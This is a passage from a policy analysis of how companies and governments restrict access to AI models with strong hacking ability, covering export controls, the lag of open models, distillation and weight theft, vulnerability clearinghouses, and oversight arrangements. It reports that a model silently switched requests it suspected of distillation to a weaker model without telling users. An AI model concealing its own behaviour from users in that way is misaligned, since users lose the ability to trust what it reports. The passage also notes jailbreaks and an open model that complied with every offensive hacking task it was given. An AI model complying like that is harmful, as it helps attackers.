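China also has the legal tools to restrict exports. Its catalogue of controlled technologies has included personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020, which gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok. The 2025 update of the catalogue did not name the weights of large language models. But the Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items, so it could quickly restrict the export of a particular model before its release.

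The Chinese government has had good reasons not to stop companies from publishing their models. Open models win Chinese companies users and influence, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. The government could reconsider if a Chinese model became clearly better at hacking than its American rivals, because publishing that model would also help foreign agencies attack Chinese networks.

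China is stricter about the flaws that a model finds. Since 2021, makers of software and network equipment have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days of discovering them. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who uses Kimi K3 to find a flaw in a widely shared program therefore cannot freely warn its foreign users. The state may also learn of the flaw while attackers can still exploit it.

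### The Wassenaar list

Governments could use the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on common controls. Its members maintain a shared list of dual-use goods, and each enforces the list through its own law. In 2013 they added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands, because they were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

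The entry covered the tools for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. Security researchers objected that the controlled technology could include an explanation of how an exploit works, so an American who reported a flaw to a German software maker might need an export licence. The US government proposed its version of the rule in 2015, received hundreds of comments, and went back to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

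The present entry applies to software "specially designed or modified" to create or operate intrusion software, so it probably does not cover a general-purpose model such as Fable 5. A model retrained to help with exploits, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, comes closer to meeting that description, but the list exempts software in the public domain and does not clearly cover hosted access. A new entry for weights could therefore miss both open models and hosted access, which is how most people use closed models.

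To be useful, an AI entry would need precise wording and an exemption for defensive work from the start. Every member of the arrangement, including Russia, would also have to agree to it, and China is not a member. A smaller group could move faster. In September 2024 the United States imposed export controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, and dropped the licence requirement for many exports to countries that adopted equivalent rules. A similar agreement on closed weights would not need forty signatories, because only a few countries have leading AI developers.

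### Shared tests and a common partner list

Governments have made more progress on shared testing. AISI deepened its partnership with Australia's institute in May, issued a joint statement with Germany in June, and tested Kimi K3 with CAISI in July. But Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3's weights anyway. Sharing tests of a secret American model is harder because the developer must agree to let each government see the results, and the US government may object.

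The institutes would also need common rules on the number of attempts, the token budget and the scoring, or their results would not be comparable. They should rarely need their own copies of the weights. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that even the leading AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, as Butcher reported. Hosted access would let several institutes run the same tests without adding more places from which the weights could be stolen.

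A common list of trusted partners would help organisations that want to use a model for defence. Chatham House reports that G7 countries discussed such a scheme in June. The AUKUS defence partnership is a precedent. Since 2024, approved companies in the United States, Britain and Australia have been able to trade many military goods with each other without individual licences. For AI, one government could vet a power company at home and its allies could accept the result, so Anthropic and OpenAI would not each have to investigate the same company.

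The governments would first have to agree on what disqualifies a partner. In June, for example, a South Korean telecommunications company reportedly worried American officials. With a published rule on foreign ownership and links to China, Anthropic would have known in advance whether the company was an acceptable partner.

Members would also need some protection against sudden removal. A power company cannot rely on a model for its security if one government may withdraw it overnight, so the scheme should require notice and a reason for removal, except in an emergency. A list limited to the G7 would be too narrow, because India, South Korea and Australia are outside the G7 and all had organisations in Anthropic's June expansion.

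## How much time a restriction buys and how it is used

Vetted defenders keep their advantage only until attackers can get a similar capability elsewhere. For most attackers, the most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download without an identity check. Once open-weight models match the restricted model, the restriction does little to stop attackers, however strictly the company and the government enforce it.

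### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight AI models are about half a year behind the best closed models in hacking skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a gap of four to seven months for two older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened again over the summer.

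The gap is shorter on general benchmarks. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months between January and May. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates a gap of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

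Some of these figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers cannot easily train on private questions, so private tests usually better predict how a model will handle unfamiliar software.

The midpoint of Epoch's range for hacking skill is about 195 days. That period, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, ended on 19 October. This is only a rough guide, because rivals may take longer than average to match an unusually large jump in ability.

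### Ways past a restriction

The simplest way around a restriction is for another developer to build an equally good model. The US government tries to slow foreign developers by licensing the chips they need, but it has both loosened and tightened these controls this year. In January, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began considering applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they also need a licence to send chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary.

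Chip licences do not restrict American developers. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford and publish the model it trains on them, and the White House's framework for previews reportedly excludes open-weight models. An American company could therefore legally end another American company's head start.

A rival can also save time through distillation, because training on a stronger model's answers takes less work than discovering good ones by trial and error. Distillation usually requires many accounts, so AI companies look for groups of accounts that send similar questions in bulk.

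Restricting a model to vetted users also makes it harder to distil, because rivals cannot easily collect its answers to train their own models. After general release, filters may still block answers that contain exploits, but rivals can copy the model's general programming skill, which is a large part of what hacking requires.

The US order on advanced AI offers little against distillation. The order, as published in the Federal Register, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but sets out no specific measure for doing so. Prosecutors could try to use the wire fraud law against people who open accounts under false names, but they would rarely be able to arrest anyone working from China.

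Theft of a model's weights ends the delay that a restriction creates, because the thief can run the model immediately. A frontier model's weights may fill a terabyte or more, so a company can slow theft by limiting how quickly data leaves the computers that hold them, and can investigate any large transfer. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview through a vendor apparently never had the weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access.

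Governments can respond to theft with counterintelligence warnings and prosecutions. In January 2026, for example, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. But a conviction cannot undo the copying of a file, so preventing theft matters much more. The order calls for security requirements on models that companies lend to the government for the 30-day preview, but it sets no security standard for the companies' own servers.

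### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use American chips without importing them by renting time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and sending its data over the internet. The January chip rule partly addressed this by requiring applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places. BIS went further on 19 November with a rule that it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written (BIS, 2026).

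Under that rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips to serve other customers cannot freely switch to serving Chinese companies. Data centres already supplying such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

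"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 chip scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. At 40 per cent of top speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's order required developers to report. Splitting a training run among linked data centres would not avoid the limit, because the rule adds their computing power together.

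The rule could therefore slow the training of new models considerably, but 760 chips are plenty for running a finished one. An attacker could rent far fewer to use an existing open model against a company. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's stated aim, which is to hinder the training of advanced models. The rule is much better suited to that than to preventing attacks this winter.

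### From a flaw to a patch

Defenders gain from the delay only if they repair software during it. Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for this purpose, working with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. Industry takes part voluntarily.

The work begins with finding flaws. If several companies have early access to a powerful model, they might all scan the same popular web server while nobody looks at a file-transfer program that thousands of hospitals use. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent this by dividing up the scanning. The order also has it look for flaws itself.

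Someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real. A model may report a missing check in the file-transfer program when another part of the program already performs that check. To rule this out, a tester runs the program and tries to trigger the flaw. False reports waste the time of open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In August, CISA released a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps with this checking, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

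Confirmed flaws go into a queue. The order directs the clearinghouse to prioritise repairs but doesn't specify how. A sensible ranking would depend on how many important systems use the software, whether an attacker can reach it from the internet, and whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. A moderately serious flaw in the hospitals' file-transfer program might then come before a worse one in software that runs only on isolated machines.

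The maker of the software normally writes the patch, and the clearinghouse helps to distribute it. Timing matters at this stage because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues tested this in October with fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

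This result means that open-source projects should leave as little time as possible between publishing a fix and delivering the update. A clearinghouse that sends maintainers hundreds of reports could make matters worse if the fixes then sit in public code for weeks before users receive the update. The result does not mean that GLM-5.3 could have found the flaws alone, because writing an exploit from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

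### Gold Eagle so far

The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline for forming it. It said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws and prioritising them. The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

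Open-source groups and critical infrastructure companies also take part, but the administration has not named them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to join, and that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

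Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make one. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and the order requires it to use that power, but a private hospital or software firm can ignore the clearinghouse's ranking. Companies that find flaws can also choose to report them to state or private schemes, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. If more of them report elsewhere, Gold Eagle can prevent less duplication.

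Gold Eagle's launch announcement gave no figures, and there seems to be no public count of the flaws it has received or helped to fix. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That more modest aim seems realistic, because ranking flaws takes fewer staff than fixing them and the government often knows which ones foreign hackers are using.

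A central store of reports on unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to a thief. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers had questioned bank regulators about cybersecurity after the breach of a Treasury system. Nothing suggests that the intruders reached Gold Eagle, but the Treasury should explain how it stores reports before asking companies to send more.

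### Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

The order separately directs CISA to "facilitate access" to security tools for these small operators, including covered frontier models where appropriate, but it gives the operators no money. The budget office only had to check whether existing grants could support applicants developing AI to detect flaws. Those grants would go to toolmakers rather than to a hospital that needs another technician.

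Small operators write little of their own software. A rural hospital buys its patient-record system and its scanners from suppliers, and often cannot change either without their help. Giving a supplier access to a powerful model would protect every hospital that uses its products. Each hospital would still need someone to install the update, preferably when the scanner is not in use, and a backup plan in case the update fails.

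Community banks are in a similar position because many rely on a few large companies to process their transactions. Local utilities may be harder to help. Some run equipment that is decades old and no longer gets updates, so their best protection may be to disconnect it from the internet, which doesn't require a frontier model.

### How many systems stay exposed

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of patching matters. Suppose the only attackers are people waiting for an open model, and they get one 195 days after defenders get the restricted model. Suppose also that patches are available from the start and that defenders install them on half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days. The share still exposed when attackers catch up is then:

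(1/2)^((gap − delay) / halving time)

If defenders start without delay, the share of systems still exposed is (1/2)^(195/60), or about 10.5 per cent. If they start 30 days late, it is (1/2)^(165/60), or about 15 per cent. In a group of 100,000 systems, the 30-day delay leaves about 4,400 more exposed.

| Gap before attackers catch up | Time to patch half of what remains | Exposed with no delay | Exposed after a 30-day delay |
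|---|---|---|---|
| 195 days | 60 days | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| 93 days | 60 days | 34.2% | 48.3% |
| 195 days | 120 days | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| 195 days | 30 days | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The 60-day halving time is an illustrative assumption. The 93-day row uses Raschka's figure for general ability, in case hacking skill spreads at the same rate. Halving patching time has the same effect as doubling the gap, so a government that cannot hold back rivals for a year might achieve as much by helping defenders patch twice as fast.

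Real patching is less regular. Large companies often install an urgent update within days, while some old medical devices never get one, so exposure may fall quickly and then level off. Some attackers, such as states with good models of their own, will not wait 195 days. Developers also need time to write a patch before anyone can install it.

This last assumption is the most doubtful. When the security firm VulnCheck counted Project Glasswing's reports after five months, only about 9 per cent of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers had a confirmed fix, whereas the calculation implies that defenders would have patched 82 per cent of systems by then. Some reports were probably recent, and the fixes may have covered the most important flaws. Even so, for many of the flaws that AI has found, the share of systems still exposed after 195 days is probably far above 10.5 per cent.

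### Flaws the government may want to keep

The NSA takes part in the clearinghouse and also breaks into foreign networks. An unrepaired flaw in a phone or router might let the agency read a foreign general's messages. Telling the manufacturer about the flaw would protect Americans who own the same device, but would eventually end the NSA's access.

The US government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to both the public and the manufacturer submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with an interest has five business days to respond.

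If agencies disagree about whether to disclose a software flaw, their experts try to settle the matter. If they can't, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which has members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it tries to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. Each year, it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

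The process has a significant exception for flaws that an agency bought or received from a foreign partner under an agreement that forbids disclosure. Such an agreement can keep the flaw out of the normal review.

The best-known failure of this balancing involved EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA reportedly used for about five years. The agency warned Microsoft after losing control of the exploit, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the patch. Earlier disclosure would have given the hospitals years instead of two months to install the patch, although some would surely still have been late.

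AI strengthens the case for disclosing secret software flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders would independently discover only about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of such flaws within a year. At that rate, an agency could keep most flaws for a long time with little risk that others would find them. Now a foreign agency's model may find the same flaws as an American one, and open models may be able to find them about 195 days later. The yearly review is too slow, since a flaw could become easy for criminals to find before the board looks at it again.

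The process also handled few flaws before AI began to find them in large numbers. The Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, too many for agencies to discuss each one over several meetings.

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the launch announcement mentions the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so it is unclear whether the NSA can ask to delay the repair of a flaw that a company has reported to Gold Eagle. That possibility may deter foreign companies from reporting flaws, even if the agency never asks for a delay. The administration could remove most of the doubt by promising that every confirmed flaw a company submits will go straight to the software's maker. It would lose a few intelligence opportunities but would probably receive many more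 reports.

### Does restriction hurt defenders more than attackers?

Critics argue that restrictions mostly hurt people who obey rules, because a criminal can use an open model, a stolen account or a jailbreak while an honest security worker waits for approval. A June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) supports part of this view. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from attackers.

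Open models refuse fewer harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The critics can also cite the June export controls on Anthropic's models, which took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders and did nothing about the open models that attackers could use.

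The usual reply is that defenders can download the same open models, so a security worker without access to Mythos is no worse equipped than a criminal without it, and benefits from any patches that Mythos users produce. This argument is persuasive for widely shared software such as Linux, but much less so for software that a company wrote for itself, because the only outsiders looking for its flaws will be attackers.

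Uren's conclusion also seems premature. In the July tests, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on ExploitBench, while the most capable models often did. Restricting those models therefore still denied a capability to people who relied on open ones. The Firefox result suggests that this was less true by late October.

The benefits of a restriction therefore shrink relative to its harms as it ages. In the first weeks, attackers who depend on public tools have nothing comparable, and careful vetting does defenders fairly little harm. Six months later, the same vetting may keep a hospital's security contractor from using a capability that criminals can download. Companies and officials could plan for this by setting a review date when they impose a restriction, testing the best open models on that date, and giving more defenders access as open models catch up.

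## Company control and government control compared

The decision about who may use a dangerous model can rest with the company that built it, with a government, or with both. American companies and officials have tried or proposed four main arrangements:

- Under company control, the developer alone chooses the users and the release date, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview.
- Under a government preview, officials see the model early and can give advice, but the developer still decides when to release it. This is roughly what Executive Order 14409 describes.
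- Under government approval, the developer needs official consent for its users or its release. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 worked this way in practice, and a licensing law would make it formal.
- Under certification with a veto, an independent body inspects and certifies the developer, while the government keeps an emergency power to halt a model. Nobody has yet set this up for AI.

| | Company control | Government preview | Government approval | Certification with a veto |
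|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of the model** | Best | Good if the company is candid | Depends on staff and access | Good if inspectors work inside the company |
| **Knowledge of threats** | Mostly its own users | Officials can warn the company | Best | Weak without security clearances |
| **Speed** | Hours | Up to 30 days before partners get access | Days to months | Slow to certify, quick to halt |
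| **Conflict of interest** | Sales | Sales, and agencies' own use of the model | Agencies' own use, and politics | Whoever pays the certifier |
| **Accountability to the public** | Little | Little while the rules are secret | Elections and courts, if decisions are public | Published findings, and court review of a veto |
| **Small firms and foreigners** | Can try another company | Insiders learn the rules first | One refusal may cover every company | Certification costs money, but other countries might accept it |
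| **Main risk of abuse** | Restrictions that protect the business | Quiet pressure | Favouritism and delay | A lenient certifier or a misused veto |

### Who knows enough to decide

A developer has months of test results and can see how customers use its model, but it knows little about attackers who use other tools. Governments have the opposite problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI policy blueprint, points out that the US government has classified intelligence on cyber and weapons threats but lacks model access, testing methods and the labs' talent. Civilian testers would also need clearances, and agencies would need better ways to share classified data with them.

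The shortage of talent was acute in June. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had contributed to the administration's AI strategy, wrote the Foundation for American Innovation essay on the GPT-5.6 preview. He knew nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. Senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days, and the rest of its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos. Ball predicted that officials without a safety standard would refuse every lab's request to release a model. That prediction was too strong, since officials cleared GPT-5.6 twelve days later, though without publishing a standard.

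Giving officials a preview of a model is an easy way to combine what the company and the government know, provided the company is candid. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who discover a dangerous biological ability may hesitate to tell officials for fear of a crackdown. Giving officials the power to approve releases would strengthen that fear, so companies would also have to be legally required to report what they find.

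### Private firms and a public danger

Critics of company control object that private firms are rationing protection against a danger they helped to create. A hospital that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing had no say in the decision and no right to an explanation. The Stimson Center argues that restricting access also concentrates power over AI in a few companies and agencies, and would rather put the effort into stronger defences. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's budget for 2027. But stronger defences take time to build, and the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

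The company's financial interest can distort its decisions in both directions. Ball writes that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Ball argues from this that delay is expensive, but the need to recover that cost quickly also gives a company a strong reason to release too early.

A company can also restrict a model to protect its business. When Fable 5 detected a risky request, it switched to a weaker model and told the user, but at launch it didn't tell users about the switch if the request looked like distillation. According to the Stimson Center, researchers saw this as an attempt to hamper open-source research, and Anthropic apologised and made the switches visible two days after launch. Complaints worked quickly here, but one applicant rejected from an access programme has less influence than many researchers complaining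 together.

Amodei defends company leadership by describing a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House accord later that month called for similar steps across the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's plans to go public.

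Neither leading company now argues that it should decide everything alone. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks. OpenAI's blueprint would give the government less power. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan observes that this rule would constrain companies least when the testers were busiest, and suggests giving late testers a limited extension instead.

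### The checkpoint as a political tool

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any official who can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. The official might begin by demanding safeguards against cyberweapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, where a light registration rule became a licensing system when regulators began withholding approval until a chatbot's politics satisfied them.

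American broadcasting is a closer comparison than China, where companies have no independent courts to turn to. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses television stations, publicly threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day. The show returned within a week and no station lost its licence, but the threat seems to have kept the show off the air for several days without any formal decision.

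Loesel prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, which gives officials less leverage but leaves them unable to stop a company that ignores a bad result. The R Street Institute worries about the leverage officials already have, and describes the June export order as a standing tool that any later administration could use against an inconvenient company without showing actual harm.

Government decisions can also disadvantage foreigners. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Ball called the June order "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen chip controls on China while cutting off close allies from Anthropic's models. Company control did not guarantee equal treatment either, since Anthropic chose only American launch partners for Glasswing.

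A voluntary preview can benefit officials and large developers while disadvantaging everyone else. Just Security argues that leading companies help write the rules and gain a government ally against competitors. After Trump signed the order, the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach agencies "proactively" and position themselves as trusted partners, which is easier for a company with Washington lawyers. A preview also makes it unclear who is responsible for limiting access. When only about 20 companies received GPT-5.6, OpenAI could attribute the limit to the government's request, while the government could say OpenAI had complied voluntarily.

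### Blocking power with written limits

Supporters of a statutory process accept much of the criticism of both company control and government control. They want the government to be able to block a dangerous model, but only under rules Congress has written. Rozenshtein asks for meaningful standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also keep the power to override restrictions. The override would be weak because, under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to reverse an executive decision in this way.

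Two days before the June export order, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that included possible limits on an agency's power to act. The agency could act if a developer had not completed its required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency might have to sue to get a remedy, but in an emergency it could impose one that would lapse unless a court upheld it. It would also have to hold all models of equal capability to the same standard. A judge could apply that rule by comparing test results, which is much easier than determining an official's motives.

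One of Anthropic's options would restrict officials too much, because it would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. For example, the NSA might learn that foreign hackers have got past a model's filters and are preparing an attack. If the evaluator had found no significant risk months earlier, the agency might have no grounds to act. An emergency power should allow officials to act on their own intelligence, which companies lack, and require them to show it to a judge soon afterwards.

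### Hiring the inspector

Certification takes routine decisions away from both the seller and elected politicians. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that government-supervised private bodies certify developers who chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection has a serious drawback, because a hospital that lost its records to an attacker using a certified model might be unable to recover its losses from the developer. Anthropic says in its framework that compliance alone should not give a company immunity.

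In the 2026 essay, Ball also suggested that the government could buy only from certified companies and expected insurers and large customers to avoid uncertified ones. Ball disclosed an upcoming job at OpenAI and a tie to Fathom, which calls the certifying bodies "independent verification organizations".

Ball argues that private inspectors could earn far more than civil servants and might win more trust abroad than an arm of the US government. Karpf thinks pay is a serious problem either way. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an inspector doing similar work beside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If inspectors earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's own investors. Karpf compares these inspectors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company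 collapsed. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they check, but Karpf attributes their success to legal backing and the threat of large fines.

Khan questions whether AI needs private certifiers at all. They make sense for FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, because officials would have too many products to check. With about five frontier labs, the government could run the tests itself, at least until there were too many model versions. Khan also warns that audits and tests could become a barrier for a start-up just as it reaches the frontier.

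If Congress chooses private certifiers, the best safeguard in Anthropic's framework is for the government to assign them at random in high-stakes cases. A developer then could not pick a lenient certifier or drop a strict one. The framework also suggests paying certifiers from a common industry fund and requiring a waiting period before they may work for a lab.

Ball would inspect the company rather than each model, because labs produce many models and may soon change them daily. But a company can deceive inspectors who check only its procedures. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the procedures of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP secretly filled many implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. An AI certifier should therefore also test the model that customers use, from an ordinary account and without warning.

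### Aircraft inspectors and drug approval

Amodei wants to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX. Late in development, Boeing gave a flight-control program called MCAS more power over the plane, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The program contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this checking and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. Evaluators inside AI companies would need similar protection, and developers would need to report changes they make after a test.

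The MAX also shows that an emergency power is useless if officials hesitate to use it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the plane keep flying. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. Their earlier action is a good argument for letting foreign institutes such as AISI test American models.

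The comparison with aircraft fails in important ways. Engineers know most of the ways a wing can break, while jailbreakers deliberately look for new ways to get around a model's safeguards. Regulators can also ground every plane of one type, but they cannot withdraw every copy of an open-weight model.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, preferred the approach used for drugs, which makers must prove safe before selling. The June order ruled out compulsory approval, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order also created the kind of benchmark an approval system would need.

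Drug approval is too slow to copy directly. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, although the agency's final review usually takes only about a year. Even a year would be too long for a hacking model if open models caught up in six or seven months. Regulators also have a reason to delay, because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the patients who died waiting for a good one. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, since few people would connect a successful attack with a model that defenders had not yet received.

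However, it would be useful to copy the way drug law divides decisions. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a medicine and for what purpose, but doctors decide which patients get it. Officials could set the conditions for a restricted model, inspect how companies vet customers, and leave the individual choices to the companies. Officials would then have fewer chances to exclude an organisation they disliked. AI companies would still need closer inspection than doctors, because they profit from the customers they approve, while doctors do not usually profit from selling the drugs they prescribe.

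### A utility refused access

*As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning* (Shea, 2026) reports that cyberattacks increasingly threaten cash-strapped communities in the Midwest, and that attackers are using AI to strengthen their attacks. If a small Ohio water utility applied for a restricted model, the company might refuse because the utility's security is too weak.

Under company control, the utility can improve its security and reapply, or try a competitor with different rules. It has no right to an independent appeal. A government preview changes little, although officials could speak up for the utility. Government approval is riskier for the utility, since one refusal might shut it out of every company's programme. But a statute could entitle it to a hearing and to reasons for the refusal, which companies don't have to provide.

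A certifier could check a sample of refusals to see whether the company followed its published criteria, though the certifier would not decide the application. These checks might help later applicants more than this one.

### A disputed technical finding

Officials may learn of a jailbreak in a model already on sale and consider it dangerous, while the company says that weaker models give the same help. Whoever is right, the model stays on sale during the dispute under company control and comes off sale under government approval. Having the dispute during a preview would be less disruptive, because no customers would yet depend on the model, but people often find jailbreaks only after release.

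With certification and a veto, officials could halt the model for a few days while a certifier tried the same requests on it and on the weaker models. This should be a different certifier from the one that approved the model, so that it isn't judging its own work. The certifier would also need staff with security clearances in case the government's evidence was secret.

Settling the dispute over Fable 5 would have required an agreed scale of severity as well as tests, because Anthropic also denied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

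### An administration that dislikes one developer

Company control protects a developer unpopular with officials less than it might seem, as the export controls and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic showed. A preview would give hostile officials early knowledge of the developer's plans and influence over its first customers. Government approval is the most dangerous arrangement for such a developer, because officials could leave its application unanswered without giving a reason.

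Under certification with a veto, the administration would have to issue an order to block a certified model. The developer could challenge the order in court by pointing to similar models that officials had not blocked. The administration might pressure the certifier instead, since the government would license certifiers. Having several certifiers with fixed licence terms would make this harder.

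These protections would achieve little if the government kept its older powers unchanged. A president who wanted to punish a developer could send another export-control letter instead of using the new veto. The Center for American Progress would therefore require disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whichever law the administration used.
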